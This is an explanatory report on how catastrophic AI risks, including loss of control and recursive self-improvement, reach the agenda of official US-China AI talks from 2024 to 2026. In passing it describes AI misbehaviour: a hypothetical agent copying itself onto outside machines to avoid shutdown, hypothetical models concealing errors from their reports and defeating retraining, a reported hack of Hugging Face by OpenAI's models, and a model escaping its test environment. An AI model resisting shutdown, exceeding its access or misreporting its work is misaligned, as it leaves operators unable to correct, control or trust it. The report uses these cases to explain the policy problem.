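# Which catastrophic AI risks governments can put on the agenda of international talks

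## What official AI talks are, and which risks are in dispute

Official AI talks, which diplomats call Track 1, are meetings where government representatives from different countries discuss AI. The United States and China held their first bilateral meeting of this kind in May 2024, and their presidents discussed AI at summits in 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from Brookings, a Washington research institute, the United Nations brought together all 193 of its member states that summer for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A separate series of international AI summits has run since 2023.

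Governments raise many concerns in official AI talks, including restrictions on chip sales and how much say poorer countries have in the rules. Another is catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of vital systems through misuse, accident or loss of control. Governments treat some of these risks as ordinary security matters, but consider others speculative or too sensitive to raise with a rival.

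### What an agenda does

An agenda is the list of topics that the parties to a meeting agree in advance to discuss. It matters in diplomacy because officials speak for their states and may discuss only what their superiors have cleared. Before the meeting, the ministries concerned agree on a position on each topic and write instructions for the delegation. If the other side raises something outside those instructions, the delegates usually promise to report it home. A risk that is not on the agenda can still come up in an opening statement or over dinner, but nobody in the room has the authority to say anything new about it.

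The choice of topic also affects which ministries send people. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) records that the American delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks on AI risk and safety came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese side included the foreign, science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. Two years later the two governments handled AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported beforehand that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead for the United States. Trade and finance officials know tariffs and export licences well, but they are less likely to have tested a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day).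 A discussion of how such models fail would need people who have tested them.

A government that accepts an agenda item also admits that the problem exists and that the other side may legitimately ask about it. Critics at home may then ask why the government encourages companies to build a technology it calls dangerous. The admission can also cause difficulties abroad. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, gives an example from his time as national security adviser to President Joe Biden. The United States wanted a joint statement with China on AI and nuclear weapons, which was hard to get even though its content was close to common sense. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Chinese officials who took up the subject with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

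### Official and unofficial talks, dialogue and negotiation

Researchers, former officials and company executives from different countries also meet to discuss AI without representing their governments. These unofficial talks are called Track 2. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join them, often in a private capacity. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, began working with the Brookings Institution in October 2019, according to its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). That was more than four years before the Chinese and U.S. governments held their first talks on AI.

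People in unofficial (Track 2) talks don't need government instructions, so they can take up a topic long before a ministry would. Former officials have the same freedom when they speak in public. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Her speech did not commit the Chinese government to anything. According to the same article, the views of Chinese experts are not official policy either, though they help shape the debate inside the country. Only officials can bind a state or order a ministry to answer a call. Sullivan considers Track 2 valuable and wants it to continue, but sees "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement".

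Official talks can be dialogues or negotiations. In a dialogue, each side explains how it sees a problem and listens to the other, and neither takes on new obligations. In a negotiation, officials bargain over a text that both governments will have to stand behind. American officials treated the Geneva meeting as a dialogue. CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reports that they stressed US policies were not up for negotiation, and Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024) reports that they expected no binding commitments. By contrast, Sullivan says the statement on nuclear weapons, which amounts to one sentence, took more than a year to negotiate.

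The distinction matters for agendas because a government gives up little by letting a topic into a dialogue. The two presidents' arrangement of September 2026 is a dialogue. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of what the leaders agreed from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the arrangement's purpose as to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". That item names no particular risk.

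Outsiders learn about most of these conversations from readouts, the accounts that governments publish after a meeting, and the two sides' readouts may differ. After Geneva, American officials said they had raised concerns about China's "misuse of AI", while Chinese officials said they had rebuked Washington over its "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). Each government was writing partly for its own public. A topic that appears in only one readout is weak evidence of a shared agenda, because the two delegations may have discussed it at length, or one may have mentioned it while the other moved on.

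Short of a treaty, governments can agree on a confidence-building measure, a step such as a notification or an exchange of information that reduces suspicion without limiting either side's capabilities. The September 2026 list contains one for AI, a channel for either government to contact the other about an AI incident. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, a much older type of confidence-building measure. A treaty that capped what each side may build would require more, above all verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but that it is far harder to count algorithms or find out everything a single algorithm can do. Steps that need little or no checking are therefore an attractive place to begin.

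### Four groups of risk

The risks that governments might discuss fall roughly into four groups.

**Military use** covers what armed forces do with AI, including what they do by mistake. For example, software that reads radar data might report an incoming missile where there is none, leaving the officers on duty only minutes to decide whether to believe it. Sullivan expects a growing risk that an AI system sets off a conflict nobody intended as both militaries adopt AI and make decisions faster.

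**Misuse by non-state actors** is the deliberate use of AI to do harm by people outside any government, such as terrorists or criminals. For example, a terrorist group could use a model to design a pathogen that resists existing treatments. Misuse in general also includes misuse by states, and the American complaint in Geneva concerned China. Rival governments can discuss misuse by non-state actors more easily because neither government is the suspect.

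**Loss of control** means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. A chatbot that insults a customer acts against its operator's intentions, but this is not loss of control, because the operator can quickly take it offline. Suppose instead that an operator tells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, to keep an online service running. The agent treats its own shutdown as a threat to the service and copies itself onto machines the operator cannot reach. This is loss of control, and there is no attacker to deter or arrest. Researchers often trace such behaviour to misalignment, which Sullivan defines as a system's pursuit of aims other than those its creators intended.

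**Recursive self-improvement** (RSI) means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. For example, a laboratory's current model might design and run the experiments behind the next model, which then does the same job faster. RSI is a way of developing AI that a company may choose deliberately. It is a risk because it could happen so fast that it leaves little time for testing or gives one company or country a sudden lead.

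Recursive self-improvement and loss of control are easy to confuse, but the first can happen without the second. In a hypothetical case, a company has a model that does AI research. The first version takes six months to produce a second, more capable one, the second takes three months to produce a third, and the third takes six weeks to produce a fourth. At every stage, the engineers approve the plan, the model does what they ask, and they can switch it off.

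Its safety team, however, needs two months to test a new version. That was fast enough when the second version took three months to build the third, but the third finishes building the fourth before the team has finished testing the third. A competitor is close behind, so the managers let the third version test the fourth instead of waiting. Nobody knows that training has left the third version with a fault that makes it omit from its reports any problem that would delay the work. It passes the fourth version, which has the same fault. Some rounds later, the engineers notice that the newest model is concealing errors and try to retrain it. The retraining fails, but they don't find out, because earlier versions wrote and scored the only tests they have. At that point the company has lost control as well.

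Loss of control can happen without RSI, as the agent that copied itself shows, and RSI does not have to lead to it. A company that slowed down for its testers might avoid losing control, and nobody knows whether each round of research would go so much faster than the one before. Experts disagree widely about the pace of AI. Sullivan describes some people who see a "normal" technology that the world will take decades to adopt fully, and others who think an explosion towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is only a few years away.

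The groups also overlap in practice. The newsletter article summarises an analysis in which Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. An accident in a company's data centre would then become a military matter between two states.

### Why the United States and China

Sullivan calls the United States and China the world's only AI superpowers, and an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argues that no one else has the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective rules. If either country rejected a limit on dangerous AI, the limit would not cover much of the most advanced work. Other states still have a claim to be heard, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai objects to any arrangement that turns AI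 governance into a closed club of a few technological powers.

### The meetings so far

- **November 2023, Bletchley Park, England:** the United States and China both signed the declaration of the first international AI summit.
- **November 2023, Woodside, California:** Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.
- **May 2024, Geneva:** American and Chinese officials held the first of those talks.
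- **November 2024, Lima:** Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **May 2026, Beijing:** Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- **September 2026, New York:** the two countries' trade delegations held a first AI dialogue.
- **September 2026, Washington:** Trump and Xi agreed on further dialogue and on the channel for AI incidents.
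- **November 2026, Shenzhen:** Trump and Xi talked about human control of AI during an Asia-Pacific economic summit.

In Washington, the leaders set the next session of the AI dialogue for November 2026. A Caixin column by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), whose title asks what the dialogue should discuss next, still listed November as the planned date on the 24th of that month. Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

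Military use was the first of the four groups to appear in a joint statement by the two presidents, at Lima. Misuse by non-state actors had official support as a topic by May 2026, when Bessent described the coming talks as an effort to keep powerful models away from such actors. Neither the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons nor the Washington item on the AI dialogue mentions loss of control or recursive self-improvement, although several of the Chinese scholars in the newsletter's survey list loss of control among the dangers the two countries share. Severity alone cannot explain why some risks reach official agendas and others do not, since a system that nobody can stop might do as much harm as a terrorist's pathogen.

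## How a topic reaches the table in US–China talks

A topic reaches official US–China talks on AI only after several separate decisions, and either government can drop it at any of them. The usual order has six steps, though some overlap.

1. The two presidents agree that their governments will talk about AI. This is the mandate, and officials on both sides rely on it as their permission to meet. Leaders can lose a topic here by describing the talks so broadly that no ministry has to prepare for it, or by saying in public that they don't want it.
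2. Each government names a lead ministry. The lead tends to put forward topics it has powers over, and a topic that belongs to some other ministry may have no sponsor.
3. The two sides propose topics and say what they won't discuss. Either can refuse a topic, or accept it only in a milder form.
4. Each government chooses its delegation. If nobody on one side can answer questions about a topic, that side can do little more than read out a prepared position.
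5. The delegations meet, and a quarrel about something else can use up the time.
6. Each government publishes its readout. If a topic appears in neither, officials who want to continue with it have no public text to cite at the next meeting.

### Geneva, May 2024

The mandate for the Geneva talks came from the Woodside summit of November 2023. According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi affirmed there that government experts from both countries should meet to address the risks of advanced AI, but they didn't single out any particular risk. The delegations met on 14 May 2024. According to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the delegates were mid-level officials and neither government expected tangible results.

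The two governments chose different kinds of officials to lead their sides. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. China gave the job to the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which handles general relations with the United States, rather than to the ministry's arms control department. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter post, interprets this choice as a sign that Beijing saw the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. On this reading, Washington wanted a specialised channel for AI risks.

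The rest of the Chinese delegation included officials from the ministries, the internet regulator, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

Washington announced before the meeting that it would not negotiate over US policies. That ruled out bargaining over export controls on advanced chips, which Beijing had attacked repeatedly, but the Chinese side still rebuked the US over its restrictions during the talks. A delegation can refuse to bargain over a grievance, but it can't stop the other side from raising it.

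The National Security Council's spokesperson did not say what kind of misuse the Americans had complained about or who else was behind it, as Keaten and Chan noted. Geopolitechs guesses that the complaint concerned surveillance technology, disinformation and human rights. If that is right, the one specific danger in the American readout had little to do with catastrophic risk. The rest is general phrases about safety and risk management, so outsiders cannot tell from the readout whether anyone in Geneva discussed loss of control.

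The two governments had planned a second round but did not launch it after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). RSIS had warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about a safety dialogue and much more interested in chip controls and computing power.

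*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, by the American policy institute Asia Society, puts most of the blame on staffing. It argues that diplomats and White House generalists ran the Geneva channel, although the channel needed institutions that understood frontier models and had authority over them. The State Department envoy's post disappeared in the same transition.

Staffing may explain why the Geneva channel did not continue under a new president, but its effect is hard to separate from that of politics. A new president who wanted the talks could have found new people for them. Biden's officials also held no second round in the eight months they had left after Geneva. The long negotiation over the November 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons must have begun before the delegations met in Geneva, so the sentence was not simply a product of that channel.

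### Beijing, May 2026

Before Trump's visit to Beijing of 13 to 15 May 2026, the two governments seem to have got as far as a shortlist. Fudan University, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, gives three risks:

- unexpected failures of frontier models, or loss of control over them
- autonomous weapons that behave in uncontrolled ways
- large-scale attacks by terrorists or criminals who use open-source models, which anyone can download

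This report is second-hand, and neither government had published an agenda, but it suggests that loss of control was under consideration as a topic at this stage.

The summit's mandate was too vague for a ministry to tell whether it should draft a proposal. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had still made no formal announcement, according to Geopolitechs, so American officials had only what Trump and Bessent had said on television. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, that it was "a little hard" to put them on while the two countries were competing, and that "we want to have some guardrails".

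Bessent was more definite but mentioned fewer risks. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". That left out two of the three reported risks, autonomous weapons and loss of control. It also changed the third, which was attacks using open-source models. Terrorists can already download those, so a protocol for keeping models out of their hands makes more sense for closed models, which a company runs on its own computers and can refuse to sell. But this was a television interview rather than an agenda, and Bessent may have left things out for brevity.

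Bessent mattered because he was about to become the American lead. According to Fudan University, Reuters had reported before the summit that the two countries' trade negotiating teams were coordinating AI issues. Fudan sees this as a practical choice, since those teams met often and had a stable channel. The Asia Society adds that Bessent has long been interested in AI, and that the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations Trump had already authorised him to lead.

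The State Department's bureau for arms control and strategic stability could also have led the talks. The Asia Society considers it the natural place to discuss how AI might escalate a conflict, but doubts that an arms control framework would work for the testing and release of commercial models, because so much money depends on them. The Asia Society therefore expected each government's choice of lead to show what sort of problem that government thought AI was.

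### New York, September 2026

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on Sunday 20 September. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), is almost entirely about economic issues. It mentions AI only in the last sentence, which states that the two sides "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". According to Global Times, the same round of consultations covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier arrangement from Kuala Lumpur.

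Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The two governments had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva, but through a different channel and with different ministries. The commerce ministry named He and Bessent as the leads for the new channel, National Business Daily (2026) reported.

Bessent gave more detail about AI than the Chinese readout did. He said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He also told CNBC that he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, and he named runaway AI agents alongside non-state actors (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). Loss of control, which he had not mentioned in his May interview, was back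 in an official description of the agenda.

It probably helped that over the summer OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Bessent discussed the hack in the same interview. He blamed OpenAI's management and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. If a runaway agent is the fault of a badly run company, a government can raise the subject with a rival without admitting that nobody can control the technology.

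Trump then publicly set a limit. On 24 September, hours before he and Xi spoke at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence (his administration's name for AI in general) "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Xi, standing next to him at the White House, said that AI must always remain under human control. After Trump's post, an American official could still propose a line for reporting incidents, because it would not change how companies build AI, but a proposal to restrict what they build would have contradicted the president.

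### The exchange planned for November 2026

According to the Chinese account of the Washington summit, the next round would be in November, while the White House said "by November" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent had already told CNBC that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer held a video call on 6 November. The Chinese readout records "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions but does not mention AI (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative*, 2026).

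On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public account of the American agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), he said the administration had begun work on a new round of dialogue on Trump's instructions. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also mentioned the channel for serious incidents and warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide.

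Testing was more prominent in the reported agenda than it had been in September, and runaway agents no longer had their own item. Loss of control could still come up under testing, since tests before release can show a company whether a model will evade its operator's instructions. It could also come up under the item on human judgment, which can hardly be in command of a system that nobody can stop. But a delegation that preferred to discuss only cyberattacks could also do so under "testing" without leaving the agenda.

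It is unclear whether a separate AI session took place in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC about one result on AI, an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of that interview, mentions no separate session of officials. On 24 November the Caixin column still described the round as planned for that month.

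The two presidents' exchange on AI is the only one that can be confirmed for November. The two governments may have treated the presidents' meeting as the November round, which would fit Bessent's statement that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Officials may also have met without publicity or postponed the session. If they did meet, it is not known who attended or what they discussed.

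Ten days before he returned from Shenzhen, Bessent promised an exchange on testing models, but it does not appear in the trip's reported results. Presidents with tariffs to discuss can agree in one sentence that humans should make military decisions. They are unlikely to compare test procedures, so less familiar topics like testing depend on a session for officials.

### The expertise-authority gap

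Such a session would also need the right officials. In an analysis written before the New York meeting, the Asia Society argued that neither government could easily supply them because of what it calls the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who know most about testing frontier models often lack regulatory or political authority, and those with authority lack the specialised capacity to test them.

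Most of the US government's expertise in testing AI is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntary agreements that let CAISI evaluate advanced models, but it cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations.

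Treasury Secretary Bessent is close to the president, but his department has not traditionally had a major role in AI. The Asia Society expected his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that would want to take part.

The gap is different in China. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, can require security assessments and decides which generative AI services may operate, a power over release that CAISI lacks. But it mainly deals with online content, data and algorithms. Member institutions of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that does not test models itself, do much of the technical work. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American export blacklist since 2025, which would make its participation in talks awkward. Vice Premier He Lifeng oversees finance, domestic commerce and the trade talks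 with Washington, while another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology.

If a Chinese delegate asked what test result would lead the United States to hold back a new model, a scientist from CAISI could name a result that would worry her, but she has no power to hold the model back. Bessent could take a promise to the president, but he would need someone to tell him which test to put in it. If the Americans asked the same question, He Lifeng would have to ask a laboratory in Beijing or Shanghai, and the laboratory could not speak for the state. Both delegations would probably settle for exchanging best practices, which would not commit either side to anything.

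The National Security Agency (NSA) does have both influence and considerable AI expertise. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers since April 2024. But those tests are secret, and the Asia Society thinks an intelligence agency such as the NSA is unlikely to take part in the first rounds of talks. A June 2026 executive order also set up classified tests of cyber capabilities, for which companies may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their models before release. The order brings testers and security agencies closer together, but mainly on cyberattacks.

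The Asia Society argues that the gap helps explain why even a moment of goodwill between leaders may produce little, though it accepts that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental. The record is consistent with this. The Lima statement is about who decides on the use of nuclear weapons, and officials could agree to it without testing any model. The incident channel did not require them to agree on a test either. But governments that preferred undemanding promises would have chosen the same topics, so the record so far fits both explanations.

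The delegation lists would be better evidence. If CAISI staff and their closest Chinese counterparts attended and the talks still produced only general statements, a lack of expertise would be a poor explanation. The Asia Society said it would look for whether the Chinese team included Zeng Yi, a safety researcher who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. The Chinese readout of the New York meeting names only He, Bessent and Greer.

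### What a trade channel makes easy or hard to discuss

A channel led by the Treasury suits topics that resemble its existing work. Criminals who use a model to break into banks threaten financial stability, which finance officials already handle. These officials can also discuss what governments should expect of companies, and Bessent already had a working relationship with the large American laboratories. The channel is also better established than the Geneva dialogue, which had only one round, while the trade consultations reached their eighth in New York. Both leads can take a proposal quickly to their presidents or to people close to them.

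Military use of AI is a poor fit for a finance minister or trade negotiator, since neither commands any forces or can say how an air force would use AI to identify targets. The subject advanced in Shenzhen because the two presidents took it up themselves. Loss of control is harder to advance because it needs detailed technical work and there is no similarly simple statement for presidents to adopt.

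The trade channel also puts AI risk alongside the dispute over chips. Before the Beijing summit, Fudan University predicted that the dialogue would lean towards trade matters such as export controls. On 12 November, China Daily (2026) answered Bessent in an editorial that accused Washington of calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Four days later, and three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department again tightened the limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

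This makes it tempting to trade one subject for the other. Beijing could withhold cooperation on a safety topic until it won a concession on chips. Some Americans want to combine talks with pressure. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees some use in a safety dialogue but wants tighter export controls at the same time, according to Fudan University. Even technical requests become suspect. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model properly without access to it, and the Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily take this as a demand for American technology.

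After Shenzhen, Bessent said that rivalry over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions. That is plausible, because the understanding is a principle that requires neither side to give up chips or secrets. Rivalry is more likely to affect talks on testing frontier models, because a useful exchange may reveal what a model can do and how its developer found out.

Sharing a channel also makes the AI dialogue depend on the trade relationship. While the trade teams keep meeting, AI can stay on their agenda even in months when neither government has much to say about it. If the tariff truce broke down and the teams stopped meeting, the AI dialogue would lose its forum. The truce's future was still undecided after Shenzhen, and the presidents were expected to discuss it again in Miami in December.

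## How wording widens or narrows a topic

The name of an agenda item determines much of what delegates may say under it. If the item is "misuse of AI by criminals", a delegate who asks how the other country's laboratories would stop a model that resisted shutdown is off topic, because her question has nothing to do with criminals. She can ask it if the item is "risks related to AI", but her counterpart can then also complain about chip controls, which he will describe as a risk to fair development.

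### The two Washington texts

The American and Chinese governments each published an account of their September 2026 summit in Washington. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Xinhua and the website of the State Council, China's cabinet, published the Chinese list the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the passages on AI from both. Each passage has three sentences, and the two match so closely that the governments probably worked from a common draft.

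| | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
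| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The difference in status probably means little, since most of the Chinese list is in the present tense.

The phrase **"risks and benefits"** excludes almost nothing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in May the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance. Neither "development" nor "governance" appears in the September passages. Washington would have found "governance" hard to accept. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). It is not known whether American negotiators had "governance" removed.

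The broader phrase did not resolve that disagreement. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* ("Jointly promote the healthy and orderly development of global AI", 2026), a commentary from the state-run China Economic Net, welcomes the dialogue as a forum for global rules and joint research. The risks it lists include false information, leaks of private data and algorithmic discrimination, and it criticises technology and trade barriers. The phrase "risks and benefits" covers this whole programme, including the many parts Kratsios would object to.

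**"Incidents"** is just as open. In New York the Americans had proposed warnings about AI incidents that affect national security, but neither Washington text contains that condition. Stan notes that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment and engineers catch it within an hour, before it does any damage. A safety researcher would call that a serious incident, while a Treasury official might see nothing to report. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What did China and the US actually discuss on AI?"), the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026) writes that it is unsettled who would judge whether a threat to national security is serious, and that Beijing doesn't want one side to control the definition.

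The meaning of "exchange" matters more than the one-preposition difference in the date. An "exchange" could be a formal session of officials or a conversation between presidents. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) takes it to mean the meeting of Trump and Xi planned for Shenzhen. But Xinhua's own news story, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses "the next round", which sounds more like a session of officials. The wording was so loose that the presidents' talk in Shenzhen was enough for both governments to say they had kept to the text.

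### Super intelligence and superintelligence

Trump proposed a new name for AI at the UN General Assembly in September because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The executive order that defines the term, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), followed on 29 September, four days after the White House fact sheet announcing a Super Intelligence Dialogue with China.

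The order gives SI the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in American law, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This includes spam filters. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes as typically hypothetical. An "SI incident" in the official sense could therefore be a fault in a bank's fraud detector, but a researcher might take the same words to mean that a machine had outwitted its makers.

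The two meanings already conflict in American politics. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He meant the word in the older sense that researchers use, but under the order's definition his ban would also cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that have reached superintelligence in the older sense or are close to it. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Giella found federal departments using both terms, sometimes on the same web page.

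The official meaning of SI may also change, because the order gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a legal definition for Congress to consider. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, warns that federal terms could diverge from those in international standards. If Congress limited SI to the most capable systems, the American name for the dialogue would describe a narrower subject than the Chinese name, without any renegotiation.

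This matters for catastrophic risk mainly because officials lose a short name for one of the topics. An American delegate who wants to discuss AI that is far more capable than people must now describe it at length, because "Super Intelligence" officially means AI in general. In written English, the capitals and the space mark the official sense. Chinese has no capital letters and puts no spaces between words, so *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能) can have either meaning.

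The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term. Chinese officials did not contradict this, but they did not use the term themselves. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected "their choice of the term". ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) translates the quoted phrase as "the U.S. formulation". Both translations attribute the term to the Americans. With this wording, Beijing could keep writing "AI" without contradicting the White House's claim of an agreement.

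### What the common formulas cover

American and Chinese officials keep using a few phrases when they talk about AI. A useful test of each phrase's scope is whether it covers the agent from the first section, which copied itself onto outside machines to avoid being shut down.

**"Under human control"** clearly covers the agent. It also covers weapons, and a government can endorse it without admitting that control might fail. But it does not specify which humans should be in control. An operator, a company and a state censor could each claim the role, and a model that obeys one of them may disobey another. The phrase also does not cover most misuse, because a terrorist who designs a pathogen with an obedient model has that model under control.

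Official use of the phrase can also be hard to interpret. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China was moving towards the American position. The reporter contrasted China's broad programme, which included keeping AI under human control, with Washington's narrower interest in AI *anquan* (安全, a word for both safety and security) and early warnings. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language report of the briefing, Guo replied that China had always taken a constructive part in AI governance and that the United Nations should be the main channel. His reported answer doesn't mention human control, so it doesn't show whether China wanted the subject in the bilateral dialogue.

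**"Misuse"** and **"abuse"** cover the terrorist but not the agent, since nobody used the agent to do harm. Xi told Trump in Washington that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Because he mentioned "misuse" alongside "malicious use", it may include careless use, which might cover an operator who gave the agent too much freedom. The Chinese word *lanyong* (滥用) can mean either "misuse" or "abuse", so the difference between the English words may come from a translator. Both words also make it easy for one government to accuse the other, as in Geneva.

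**"Non-state actors"** avoids such accusations. Bessent used it in May to mean hackers and criminal groups, according to Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*, but taken literally it also includes private companies, so a Chinese delegate could use it to ask about OpenAI. It is less clear whether it covers hackers who work for a government but deny it. The phrase doesn't cover the agent unless "actor" is stretched to include software, and Bessent listed runaway agents separately in September.

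The wording **"best practices"** limits what delegates can do about a topic more than it limits the topic, since they compare methods and commit to nothing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue for this kind of modest exchange, covering cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures but excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. The agent could come up as a reliability failure if someone has a practice to share. Nobody has an established method for controlling an AI system far more capable than its operators, so delegates would have little to exchange on that topic under this heading.

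In May, Trump used the word "guardrails", which refers to a protective measure without specifying the danger. It might mean a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, a test before release, or a limit on how powerful a model may be. Such filters and tests are routine at many companies, but a limit on capability would contradict Trump's wish to leave the technology where it is. Two presidents can therefore both say they want guardrails and mean different things.

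### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish safety, which is protection against accidents and unintended harm, from security, which is protection against people who mean harm. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. Context often makes the meaning clear, but an agenda item may be only three or four words long, which leaves little context to go on.

Wang uses *anquan* in the same article both when he counts AI accidents and failures and when he discusses serious threats to national security. An English translator would write "safety incidents" in the first case and "security threats" in the second. The American position, as described in the reporter's question to Guo, could mean AI safety, AI security or both.

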